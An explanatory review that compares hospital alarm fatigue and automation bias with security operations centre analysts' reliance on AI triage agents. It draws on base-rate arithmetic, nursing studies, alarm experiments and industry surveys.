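# Clinical automation bias and alarm fatigue as predictors of over-reliance on AI triage agents in security operations centres

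## SOC alerts, AI triage agents and the two clinical findings

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Security tools raise an alert when they detect something that may be an attack, and the team investigates it. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and most SOCs receive more than their staff can investigate. Some SOCs now use AI triage agents, which investigate alerts and rank, dismiss or escalate them, either before a human analyst sees them or alongside one.

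Hospitals faced a similar problem earlier. Bedside monitors and prescribing software produce many warnings, and researchers have studied for decades how nurses and doctors react to them. They found that staff who hear too many alarms that need no action begin to respond slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. They also found that clinicians who work with a computer aid tend to follow it when it is wrong and to stop looking when it reports nothing, which is called automation bias. Either could plausibly affect a SOC analyst who works with an AI agent.

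### How an analyst handles an alert

Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, divides SOC work into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats, triaging alerts, investigating the important ones and responding to real threats. Machines do most of the collecting and detecting. Laptops, servers and network devices record events such as sign-ins and file transfers, and a central log system, usually a security information and event management (SIEM) system, runs detection rules over them. When events match a rule, the system adds an alert to a queue.

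People take over at triage. Usually, Tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and do forensic work (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*).

In one common type of alert, an employee's account has signed in from London and, forty minutes later, from São Paulo. The Tier 1 analyst checks which rule fired and why, looks up the employee, finds out whether they are travelling or use software that routes traffic through other countries, and reads what the account did after the second sign-in. The analyst may also compare the São Paulo IP address with lists of known malicious ones, or message the employee. The analyst then closes the alert with a short note or escalates it to Tier 2.

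*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that a thorough alert investigation takes a median of about 45 minutes and a mean of about 75. The figures come from a survey for Prophet Security, a company that sells AI for SOCs. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (SANS Institute, 2026), a sponsored paper, calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts, working without breaks, to spend even ten minutes on each alert.

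### Why most alerts are not attacks

Attacks are rare among the events a detector examines, and this alone can fill a queue with harmless alerts. Suppose an organisation records 1,000,000 events, of which 1,000 belong to attacks. Its detector flags 90% of the attack events and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. That produces 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of the 10,890 alerts in the queue are real.

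This detector's recall, the share of real attacks that it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are real attacks, is 8%. Catching all 1,000 attacks would raise precision to only 9%. Keeping recall at 90% but cutting the share of harmless items flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Ndichu and colleagues recount that Axelsson formalised this problem, the base-rate fallacy, for intrusion detection about two decades ago. They also cite a recent measurement in one large SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were attacks. That is a single site, but attacks made up a far smaller share of its alerts than in the example.

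Designers of safety systems are reluctant to reduce false alarms by making detectors less sensitive, because missing an event usually does more harm than checking a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the fail-safe approach, in which designers set thresholds so low that the system reacts to the slightest deviation and most of the resulting alarms are false.

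The 9,990 harmless alerts are of two kinds, though analysts often call both "false positives". Some are strictly false. For example, the São Paulo sign-in may have come from London, if a location database lists a London IP address under the wrong country. An engineer can fix this by correcting the database. Others are benign triggers, where the alert correctly matches its rule but legitimate activity explains it. The employee may have connected through Brazil by switching on a privacy service. Changing the rule will not reliably remove this kind of alert, because the rule does not use the facts about the employee that explain it.

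Intensive care has the same split. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites counts of 950 to 987 alarm events a day, 70.8% of them valid and 15.3% false. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* cites studies in which 85% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant. These figures come from different studies, but they need not conflict, because a valid alarm can be clinically insignificant. For example, a patient's oxygen level can dip and recover within seconds, leaving the nurse nothing to do.

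### Ranking, dismissing and escalating

An AI triage agent does much of the routine Tier 1 work. In the sign-in case, it would query the logs, look up the employee and the address, and write a verdict with reasons. It can do three things with the result.

An AI triage agent can rank an alert, which sets its place in the queue. The alert stays open, but analysts often don't work far enough down the queue to reach it. According to CIO Dive, a 2026 Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners found that organisations received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them, or about 1,600. A low rank can therefore have the same effect as a dismissal.

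An AI triage agent can dismiss an alert as benign. Some SOCs have a person confirm each dismissal, while others adopt a resolve-benign policy, which closes these alerts without human review. An agent miss occurs when the agent labels a real attack benign. Under a resolve-benign policy, no analyst is in a position to catch it.

The agent can instead escalate the alert to a human analyst, with a written account of its findings and often a recommended action. The analyst then decides how much of the work to redo. The time and effort needed to check an automated conclusion independently is its verification cost, and time spent checking reduces the time the agent was meant to save.

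Software that filters and orders alerts is older than AI agents and has a large technical literature, but there is little evidence from working SOCs. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small subset took place in production or field settings, including a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant.

### Defining the two findings

Alarm fatigue has no agreed definition. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave only loose descriptions or no formal definition. In their own working definition, staff who keep hearing alarms that are too frequent or need no action suffer sensory overload and emotional strain and become desensitised, which makes them more likely to respond late or inadequately. This definition combines a cause, a feeling and a behaviour. Much of the research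 measures the feeling, as 16 of the 27 methods listed in the review are questionnaires and scales.

For comparison with SOCs, a useful definition of alarm fatigue is behavioural: a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that need no action. For example, a nurse who has silenced the same low-oxygen alarm twenty times in a shift takes longer to reach the bed the twenty-first time, when the patient is in trouble. In a SOC, this behaviour is called alert fatigue. An analyst who has closed dozens of alerts about sign-ins from two countries closes the next one without opening the logs and misses a stolen password.

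Automation bias has a more settled definition. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) use one in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People rely on the machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence themselves. For example, a doctor might accept a computer's reading of a heart trace without examining the trace, or an analyst might read the agent's summary of the sign-in without checking the sign-in records.

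This leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. Participants using Lyell and colleagues' simulated prescribing system made this error when they withheld a safe medicine because the software wrongly warned against it. The SOC equivalent is locking a travelling director out of the company's systems because the agent wrongly reported an account takeover. An omission error is failing to notice or act because the automation gave no warning or indicated that all was well. For example, a doctor might prescribe a dangerous medicine because the software gave no warning, or an analyst might fail to act on a real takeover because the agent attributed it to a privacy service.

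The analyst's error is one of omission, even though the analyst followed advice, because the advice was an all-clear. Unlike a hospital monitor, which is quiet when it detects nothing, the agent gives reasons for its all-clear, and that may make it harder to doubt. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias among clinicians is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

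Compliance and reliance describe behaviour, whether or not it is a mistake. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) takes the distinction from work by Meyer. Compliance is responding when the automation signals a problem, as when a nurse goes to the bed because the monitor sounds or an analyst opens a case that the agent escalated. Reliance is refraining from action or checking when the automation signals no problem, as when the nurse stays with another patient while the monitor is quiet or the analyst doesn't review alerts that the agent dismissed.

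The terms "compliance" and "reliance" imply nothing about trust, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* gives this as a reason to use them. A nurse may ignore an alarm out of distrust or because another patient is bleeding. Over-reliance means deferring to the agent more than its accuracy and the consequences of error justify, and it includes too much compliance as well as too much reliance.

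### Why easing one problem may feed the other

Alarm fatigue is a tendency to respond too little to warnings. A SOC that buys a triage agent to reduce it may end up with more automation bias, which is too much deference to the machine. The earlier arithmetic shows how this can happen.

An agent that forwards 95% of the real attacks and dismisses 95% of the harmless alerts (both percentages are illustrative) would shrink the queue of 10,890 alerts to about 1,355, of which 855 would be real. Precision would rise from 8% to 63%. The analyst would then have good reason to take each alert seriously, so alert fatigue ought to ease.

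The dismissed pile now holds about 9,535 alerts, including 45 real attacks, or about one in 212. An analyst who opened fifty of these alerts at random would have roughly a four in five chance of finding no attack. Because the agent's dismissals are nearly always correct, most people would conclude after a few afternoons of this that checking is a waste of time, even though the 45 attacks would still be in the pile.

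*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that operators are more likely to monitor poorly when they work with highly reliable systems. In one of the experiments it cites, people caught more of the automation's failures when reliability was lower, but they still detected errors less well than people doing the task by hand. In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) argue that more automation in SOCs increases the risk that analysts stop looking for evidence that would confirm or contradict it.

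*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* describes compliance and reliance as "somewhat independent", and different factors affect them. So an agent could in principle improve analysts' response to escalated alerts without making them careless about dismissed ones. But if it escalated too much, analysts might tire of its escalations and still leave its dismissals unchecked.

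Alert overload can itself lead analysts to defer to their tools. Ndichu and colleagues list several ways that analysts cope with too many poor alerts, including blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the severity scores that tools assign. Over-reliance on severity scores is close to automation bias, and it can occur without an AI agent. A tired analyst can therefore show both alarm fatigue and automation bias in the same hour, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

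### How far SOCs use AI, and what they trust it to do

Published AI adoption figures for 2026 range from 1% to 79%, largely because the surveys measure different things. The SANS Institute ran two of them. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports its survey of SOC staff, and *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports its survey on AI in security generally. The Ponemon Institute ran another for Crogl, an agentic AI company, and *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (TechSpective, 2026) gives that survey's figure for SOCs. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey that Dropzone AI, another vendor, published in November.

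| Source | Who ran the survey | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Crowley | SANS Institute, 444 respondents | 79% use AI or machine learning; 36% have it in a defined SOC workflow |
| Bromiley | SANS Institute, 536 respondents | 78% actively use AI in their security strategy |
| TechSpective | Ponemon Institute for Crogl, 649 respondents | 57% of organisations with a SOC have deployed AI in it |
| Kohgadai | ViB for Prophet Security, 250 respondents | 40% run AI in the SOC; 56% are evaluating or piloting it |
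| Kelly | Dropzone AI | 39% use AI in full production; 39% use it for autonomous investigations |

Most of these surveys count any use of AI, including an analyst pasting a log into a chatbot. But the analyst firm Gartner put the market penetration of stand-alone agents at only 1% to 5% in June 2026, against 20% to 50% for AI assistants built into existing security products, according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations*. Gartner also observed that many features sold as "AI agents" are really assistants. The sponsors also matter, because three of the five surveys come from companies that sell AI for this work, and Bromiley works at Prophet Security. Everyone in the SANS AI survey belonged to an organisation that already used AI or planned to, so its 78% is not a share of all organisations.

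That survey is still the best guide to what practitioners trust AI to do, because it asked about separate tasks. Respondents ticked the areas in which they were confident in AI decisions made without human involvement:

- threat classification, 49%
- vulnerability prioritisation, 40%
- alert triage and prioritisation, 37%
- incident response, 37%
- confirming that a threat is real, 30%
- judging anomalous behaviour, 29%

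Confidence did not reach half for any task. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley said this pattern fits the tools' abilities, since they handle structured problems well but are weak on new ones that depend on context. The list of tasks did not include closing an alert as benign, which a triage agent has to do all day. That decision is the opposite of confirming a real threat, where confidence was near its lowest.

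Reported practice looks cautious. Among the AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 57% require a human to review every verdict before closure, 30% let the AI carry out low-risk actions on its own, and none allow it full autonomy. However, a reviewer who approves each verdict after reading only the agent's summary still meets the review requirement, but may not have checked anything.

The security company Swimlane surveyed 500 professionals at organisations that use AI (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*). Of these, 92% were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, but only 48% said they would rely on their own judgement if a recommendation conflicted with the available evidence or could disrupt the business. In Bromiley's sample, about two-thirds said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction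 at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than twenty times.

Those are the errors that somebody noticed. To find the rest, a SOC has to measure the agent's performance, and accuracy alone is a poor measure. In the worked example, an agent that called every alert benign would be right 92% of the time and catch no attacks. Its recall, the share of real attacks it catches, would be zero, but only 25% of Bromiley's respondents track recall.

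## How false alarms change responses in intensive care and in SOCs

In most accounts of alarm fatigue, monitors sound many alarms but few need action, so staff come to expect that the next one won't need action either, and they respond late or not at all. Hospital researchers have shown thoroughly that alarms are frequent and rarely need action, but they have much less evidence that this is what makes nurses slow. The few experiments with security alerts have found a different pattern.

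### How often intensive-care alarms need action

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced about 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent on-screen messages, but audible alarms still averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

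Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. They compared each alarm with the patient's full heart trace and with other signals, such as blood pressure. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the patient's blood pressure stayed the same. Many of the true alarms needed no action either. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm, but 93% of these ended too soon to warrant treatment.

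The 88.8% covers only six kinds of rhythm alarm. The false share is usually smaller in counts that include simpler alarms, such as those for low oxygen, but even in these counts few alarms need action. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, put the actionable share in intensive care at less than 23%. Under the international standard they adapt, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a decline in the patient's condition. Many alarms end before anyone could intervene. According to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, 87% of the 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less.

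### How people learn to discount alarms

Psychologists have studied the learned expectation in laboratories, where they can control how often alarms are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, meaning they responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. Those whose alarms were true 25% of the time, for example, answered about 25% of them. The other 10% of students answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

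Probability matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. Suppose 30% of alarms are true, and missing a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, while someone who matches probabilities by answering a random 30% of alarms is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

The losses from a missed alarm and a wasted response are rarely equal, though. If an alarm has probability *p* of being true, answering it is worthwhile when *p* times the loss from a miss is greater than (1 − *p*) times the loss from a wasted response. The example queue in the previous section held 900 real alerts and 9,990 false ones. Investigating all of them would be worthwhile if the loss from a missed attack were more than about eleven times the loss from a wasted investigation. Most organisations would probably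 say that it is, but they don't have the staff to investigate every alert.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) looked more closely at individual participants and showed that average response rates can mislead. In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, calculating orders for chemicals while an alarm system flagged containers as faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to send a flagged container for rework. Each group knew the precision of its alarms, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

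The average response rate rose with precision (the share of alarms that were true), much as probability matching would predict. But of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Another 16 answered only some, and three answered nearly all. Those who answered only some tended to answer a larger share of alarms than were true, 20% when 10% were true and 66% when half were.

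The students in this experiment had no way to check an alarm. When the researchers gave 80 other students a way to do so, ignoring almost disappeared. A check took about eight seconds and kept the student from working on the chemical orders. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, most students checked nearly all of them, and nobody ignored nine in ten. They made less progress on the orders as a result. In a third experiment, with 60 students, a check took about 14 seconds, and only three people ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In a fourth, the researchers varied workload and found that it affected how much being able to check helped. They also cite earlier work by Bliss and Dunn in which extra tasks made people ignore many more alarms.

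So expecting few alarms to be true makes people ignore them only when they can't easily check whether an alarm is true, and probably when they are busy.

In the second experiment, students increasingly acted on alarms without checking them as precision rose to 70% and 90%. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but on 82% when 70% were true and 87% when 90% were. An agent that filters out false alarms could cause the same problem in a SOC. In the previous section's example, the agent raised precision from 8% to 63%, which would move its analysts towards the range in which these students checked less.

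### How nurses respond to alarms

Researchers can't set the precision of alarms in a hospital as they can in a laboratory, so they have filmed nurses at work. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 210 hours of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital. They timed how long a nurse outside the room took to enter it, or to look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

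| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: modelled response | General ward: median response | General ward: modelled response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 2.8 min | 9.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.5 min | 8.3 min | 15.6 min |

Modelled response times rise steadily in both places, which is the most direct evidence that false alarms slow nurses down. On the general ward, however, the median observed time was shortest after 80 or more earlier alarms, and the slowdown came from the slowest responses. A quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for almost an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the group with the fewest earlier alarms.

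The study was also too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the patients' illness. A patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours differs from one who sets off ten. The nurse may already have visited several times and know that a restless child keeps dislodging a sensor, or may have fallen behind with another patient. Either would slow the response even if the nurse were just as sensitive to alarms. Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue may explain their findings.

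In a later study, the group filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports an average response time of seven minutes overall, but under one minute for actionable alarms. Nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. The hospital concluded that nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. If so, much of the delay in answering the other alarms reflected good judgement.

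Two other results from that study fit alarm fatigue better. Nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift, and those with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. But tiredness could explain the slowing over a shift, and experienced nurses may be better at telling which alarms can wait.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues found similar selectivity in a Dutch neonatal unit with private rooms (*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, 2017). They monitored ten infants for 2,369 hours and captured 5,451 critical alarms on camera. When no nurse was in the room, one entered within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms.

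This low response rate may understate how often nurses paid attention to alarms. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted only ten seconds and the typical slow-heartbeat alarm six. All critical alarms also went to a handset that the nurse carried, and in a questionnaire, nurses said they looked at it first and used what they knew about the infant to decide whether to go. A nurse who did this and saw the alarm clear would count as not having responded.

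Nurses answered a quarter of the alarms, and the odds of a response rose by about 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. The odds were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms than for low-oxygen alarms, and much lower for ventilator alarms. Nurses also responded faster to unstable infants than to those with chronic illness. Pure probability matching, in which people ignore a fixed share of alarms regardless of what they mean, would not produce this pattern.

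Selective responding can still lead staff to miss a real emergency. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose death in a prestigious US hospital received wide publicity in 2010. The monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, which they said contributed to the death.

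### Why the size of the effect is uncertain

Questionnaires are the most common way to study alarm fatigue, but they measure slow responses poorly. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 70 German nurses using one of the better questionnaires, the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire. Five of its nine items ask about effects such as headaches, confusion and poor concentration. The other four ask how the ward handles alarms, for example whether it regularly updates its instructions. The only item about speed asks whether "responsible personnel" respond quickly, so it doesn't measure the respondent's own behaviour. A nurse who finds alarms exhausting but answers every one could still get a high score.

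The four items about handling alarms also had low internal consistency, a measure of how far answers to related questions agree. It was 0.53, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. Nurses who worked more days or had more experience did not score significantly higher. This is weak evidence about the effect of exposure, because only nine of the nurses compared worked eight days a month or fewer, and only six had a year's experience or less.

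Reviews of these studies have the same problem. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, included 13 articles regardless of quality. In one, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. This is good evidence that nurses believe in the effect and are unhappy about it, but they reported both the cause and the result themselves.

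Some studies of alarm records assume a link between alarm load and alarm fatigue without showing it. Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, found that staff silenced or acknowledged only 18.8% of 6,571 alarms, and concluded that the unit had notable alarm fatigue. They assessed fatigue indirectly, from the number of alarms and how reliable staff seemed to find them. But fatigue may not explain the low response, because 28% of the alarms lasted less than ten seconds and staff may have been treating the patient when others sounded. Jämsä and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is lacking on how strongly alarm load is linked to alarm fatigue.

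*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments and found that alarm rate had a very small effect on response time. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, and this rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour. For low-severity alarms, the median was 132 seconds and rose by one second for about every five extra alarms an hour, so 30 more alarms an hour would add only about six seconds. However, confirming an alarm is less work than going to a bedside, so staff could confirm alarms promptly and still neglect patients.

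These results suggest effects ranging from a few seconds in Sweden to several minutes in Philadelphia. The studies measured different actions in different kinds of unit, so no single figure can be applied to a SOC. Klopfenstein and colleagues point out that it is also unknown whether fewer non-actionable alarms would reduce alarm fatigue. A SOC that buys an AI triage agent to reduce alert fatigue is assuming that fewer non-actionable alerts would have that effect.

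### What happens when people triage mostly false alerts

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, ran one of the few experiments on this question with security alerts. They used impossible-travel alerts, like the London and São Paulo sign-ins described earlier. Each alert listed details such as the two cities, the time between sign-ins, the number of failed logins and the likelihood that the user had a virtual private network (VPN), which can make someone appear to be elsewhere. A guide gave typical travel times and a level of concern for each city. Participants decided whether to escalate each alert to a senior analyst, or answered that they didn't know.

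The researchers recruited 52 volunteers through a US university, including students on computer security courses, and analysed the results of 51. One group saw 25 attacks and 25 false alerts. The other saw 7 attacks and 43 false alerts, a false-alert rate of 86%. Nobody told the participants how reliable the system was or whether their decisions were right.

| Result | 50% false alerts | 86% false alerts |
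|---|---|---|
| Median recall | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean recall | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Mean share of correct decisions | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |

The difference in recall was not statistically significant, but with only seven attacks per person in the 86% group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss.

The 86% group had far more false alerts to judge, which is enough to explain the fall in precision. The means in the table imply that the 50% group escalated about 78% of its attacks and 28% of its false alerts. At those rates, people working through the 86% group's queue would have escalated about 5.5 attacks and 12 false alerts, for a precision of 0.31. The 86% group escalated a slightly smaller share of its false alerts, about 23%, so its members were no worse at judging an alert.

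Only 14% of the participants' alerts were attacks, yet they escalated about 29%, so false alarms did not appear to have made them dismissive. One participant saw few clear cases but "escalated many more than that so that a threat would not go unnoticed". The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments who answered more alarms than the alarms' precision warranted may have had a similar motive.

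The clearest change in behaviour was that participants in the 86% group spent longer on each alert, an average of 21.4 seconds against 15.6 in the other group. In the hospital studies, a slow response means that the patient waits while the nurse does something else, but here it means that people looked at the alert for longer, which is almost the opposite of alert fatigue. Layman and Roden suggest that they checked more carefully, or that they had seen too few attacks to learn what one looks like. False alerts may also take longer to judge than real ones, but the researchers had not yet compared the times for each.

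The experiment could not have detected the most worrying form of alert fatigue, in which an analyst doesn't look at the alert at all. Participants had to answer every alert, had no other work to do and finished in under an hour, whereas an analyst sees the same rules fire for months.

In another experiment, reported in *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability*, Cooke (2019) had 172 psychology students look for simulated intrusions with detection systems that were 60%, 80% or 95% reliable, and observed no differences in their performance.

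### When attacks are very rare

Even in Layman and Roden's harder condition, one alert in seven was an attack. In the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues describe, the figure was about one in 10,000. An analyst there who handled 50 alerts a day would see an attack about once every 200 working days.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they examine every item. Psychologists have studied this rare-target effect separately from alarm fatigue, and it can occur without alarms. An analyst with alert fatigue may close an alert without opening the logs, whereas an analyst affected by target rarity may read the log line that shows the attack and not recognise it.

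Sawyer and Hancock tested the effect in 2018 by varying the proportion of malicious emails. According to Layman and Roden, they found that people's ability to detect these emails declined roughly logarithmically as they became rarer. The loss appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless. This may be why Layman and Roden found no significant loss at 86%, and it suggests their result is a poor guide to a SOC where attacks are a hundred times rarer still.

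Part of the problem may be a lack of practice. Layman and Roden also describe an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which one group trained on alerts of which 52% were threats, and another on alerts of which only 12% were. Both groups then judged alerts of which 32% were threats. The group that had trained with more threats caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. They had probably learned to tell threats from harmless alerts, because greater suspicion alone would have led to more false alarms.

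This matters for AI triage because an agent that removes most harmless alerts makes attacks more common among those that remain. This could help analysts recognise attacks, even if they never had alert fatigue. Attacks would be rarer among the alerts it dismisses, which could make them harder for a reviewer to recognise. In the previous section's example, one in 212 dismissed alerts was an attack, a lower rate than that of malicious emails in Sawyer and Hancock's hardest condition.

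### What analysts say about false positives

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 agreed that the number of alerts is overwhelming. The title comes from a lead analyst who put the share of false positives at 99% and added, "but we still have to look at them".

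When the researchers asked what people meant by a false positive, most of the 99% turned out to be benign triggers. One SOC received a flood of correct alerts about outdated versions of Java, because many of its customers' computers still ran them. One of its customers also sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is the name of a database command that deletes data. Attackers try to slip such commands into websites, so every sale set off an alert for an attack. The SOC could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would trigger it too.

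Benign triggers give analysts a narrower expectation than "most alerts are false". An analyst who has closed the furniture alert forty times has learned something true about one rule and one customer. Closing the forty-first quickly is reasonable, as it is for a nurse to let a brief low-oxygen alarm clear. It is also dangerous, because an attack may look the same. One interviewee said that benign activity "manifests in the same way as particular malware would".

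Analysts need to know the organisation to tell the two apart. The interviewees stressed this, and Layman and Roden cite an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowledge of the specific network improved decisions more than general expertise did. Analysts often lack that knowledge. In one SOC, analysts investigated a huge amount of unfamiliar network traffic before discovering that it came from a new security tool. The networking team, who sat next to them, hadn't known the cause either.

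The interviews don't show how analysts' behaviour changes as false positives accumulate. Managers forwarded the invitations, and nobody timed the participants' responses or checked their decisions. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that tedious validation can cause burnout and eventually desensitisation. This is plausible, but the analysts in their study mostly described the burden of continuing to check alarms. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. Loose use of the term "false positive" may explain some of that disagreement.

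### The ignored alert at Target

The best-known example of a SOC failing to act on an alert is the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, in which attackers installed malware to steal customers' payment card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had installed a $1.6 million malware-detection system some months earlier. The system detected the malware, and analysts in Bangalore escalated its alert to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that feature.

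People often cite the case as an example of alert fatigue, and it may be one. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alert, and they note that most SOCs avoid automatic responses because frequent false positives have made them distrust their tools. But their account does not establish how many similar alerts staff in Minneapolis had received or why they did nothing. Similarly, investigators of the 2010 hospital death knew that an important alarm had gone unanswered and inferred the reason afterwards.

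The analysts who first saw the alert passed it on, as Layman and Roden's participants did. The response failed when the people who received the escalation did not act.

### Why analysts may not respond as nurses do

A monitor alarm is a noise that interrupts the nurse, while a SOC alert is usually a new row in a queue. Much of what nurses complain about in Bråberg and colleagues' review, such as headaches and sensory overload, comes at least partly from the sound, so analysts may be spared it. But a silent alert is easier to neglect. An analyst who has stopped taking a rule seriously may never open its alerts, or may close each one in a few seconds with the usual note. Those quick closures would look like excellent response times in the SOC's records. Slow responses are the main sign of alarm fatigue in hospitals, but response time could therefore be a misleading measure of it in a SOC.

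A nurse also learns more by waiting than an analyst does. Most monitor alarms clear within seconds, so a brief wait shows the nurse whether the problem is lasting. A SOC alert records something that has already happened, so an analyst who postpones it learns nothing unless new evidence arrives. The São Paulo sign-in will look the same an hour later, and if it was an attack, the intruder will have had an hour to read the employee's email. However, a few minutes rarely matter as much in a SOC as they do for a patient who has stopped breathing, so the harm in a SOC comes mainly from alerts that nobody investigates properly.

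A nurse can usually check whether an alarm is real by looking at the patient, often through a window, but a SOC analyst has only logs and whatever colleagues or customers are willing to explain. Some of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees worked for companies that monitor other organisations, and depended on the data their customers chose to share. One said that an analyst without the right security clearance might never see a diagram of the network.

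Manzey and colleagues' experiments suggest that this difference matters. Their students rarely ignored alarms that they could check, but the checks took only 8 to 14 seconds. In Kohgadai's survey, the median time for a thorough alert investigation was about 45 minutes, roughly 200 times as long as a 14-second check. People may not be as conscientious when checks take that long, particularly with hundreds of alerts waiting. A busy analyst may be closer to the students who could not check at all, many of whom ignored nearly all alarms.

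Analysts can also escalate an alert, an option that bedside nurses mostly lack. A nurse who responds cautiously has to spend time going to the patient, while a cautious Tier 1 analyst can pass the alert to somebody else. Escalating had no downside for participants in Layman and Roden's experiment, so it is not surprising that they escalated twice as many alerts as there were attacks.

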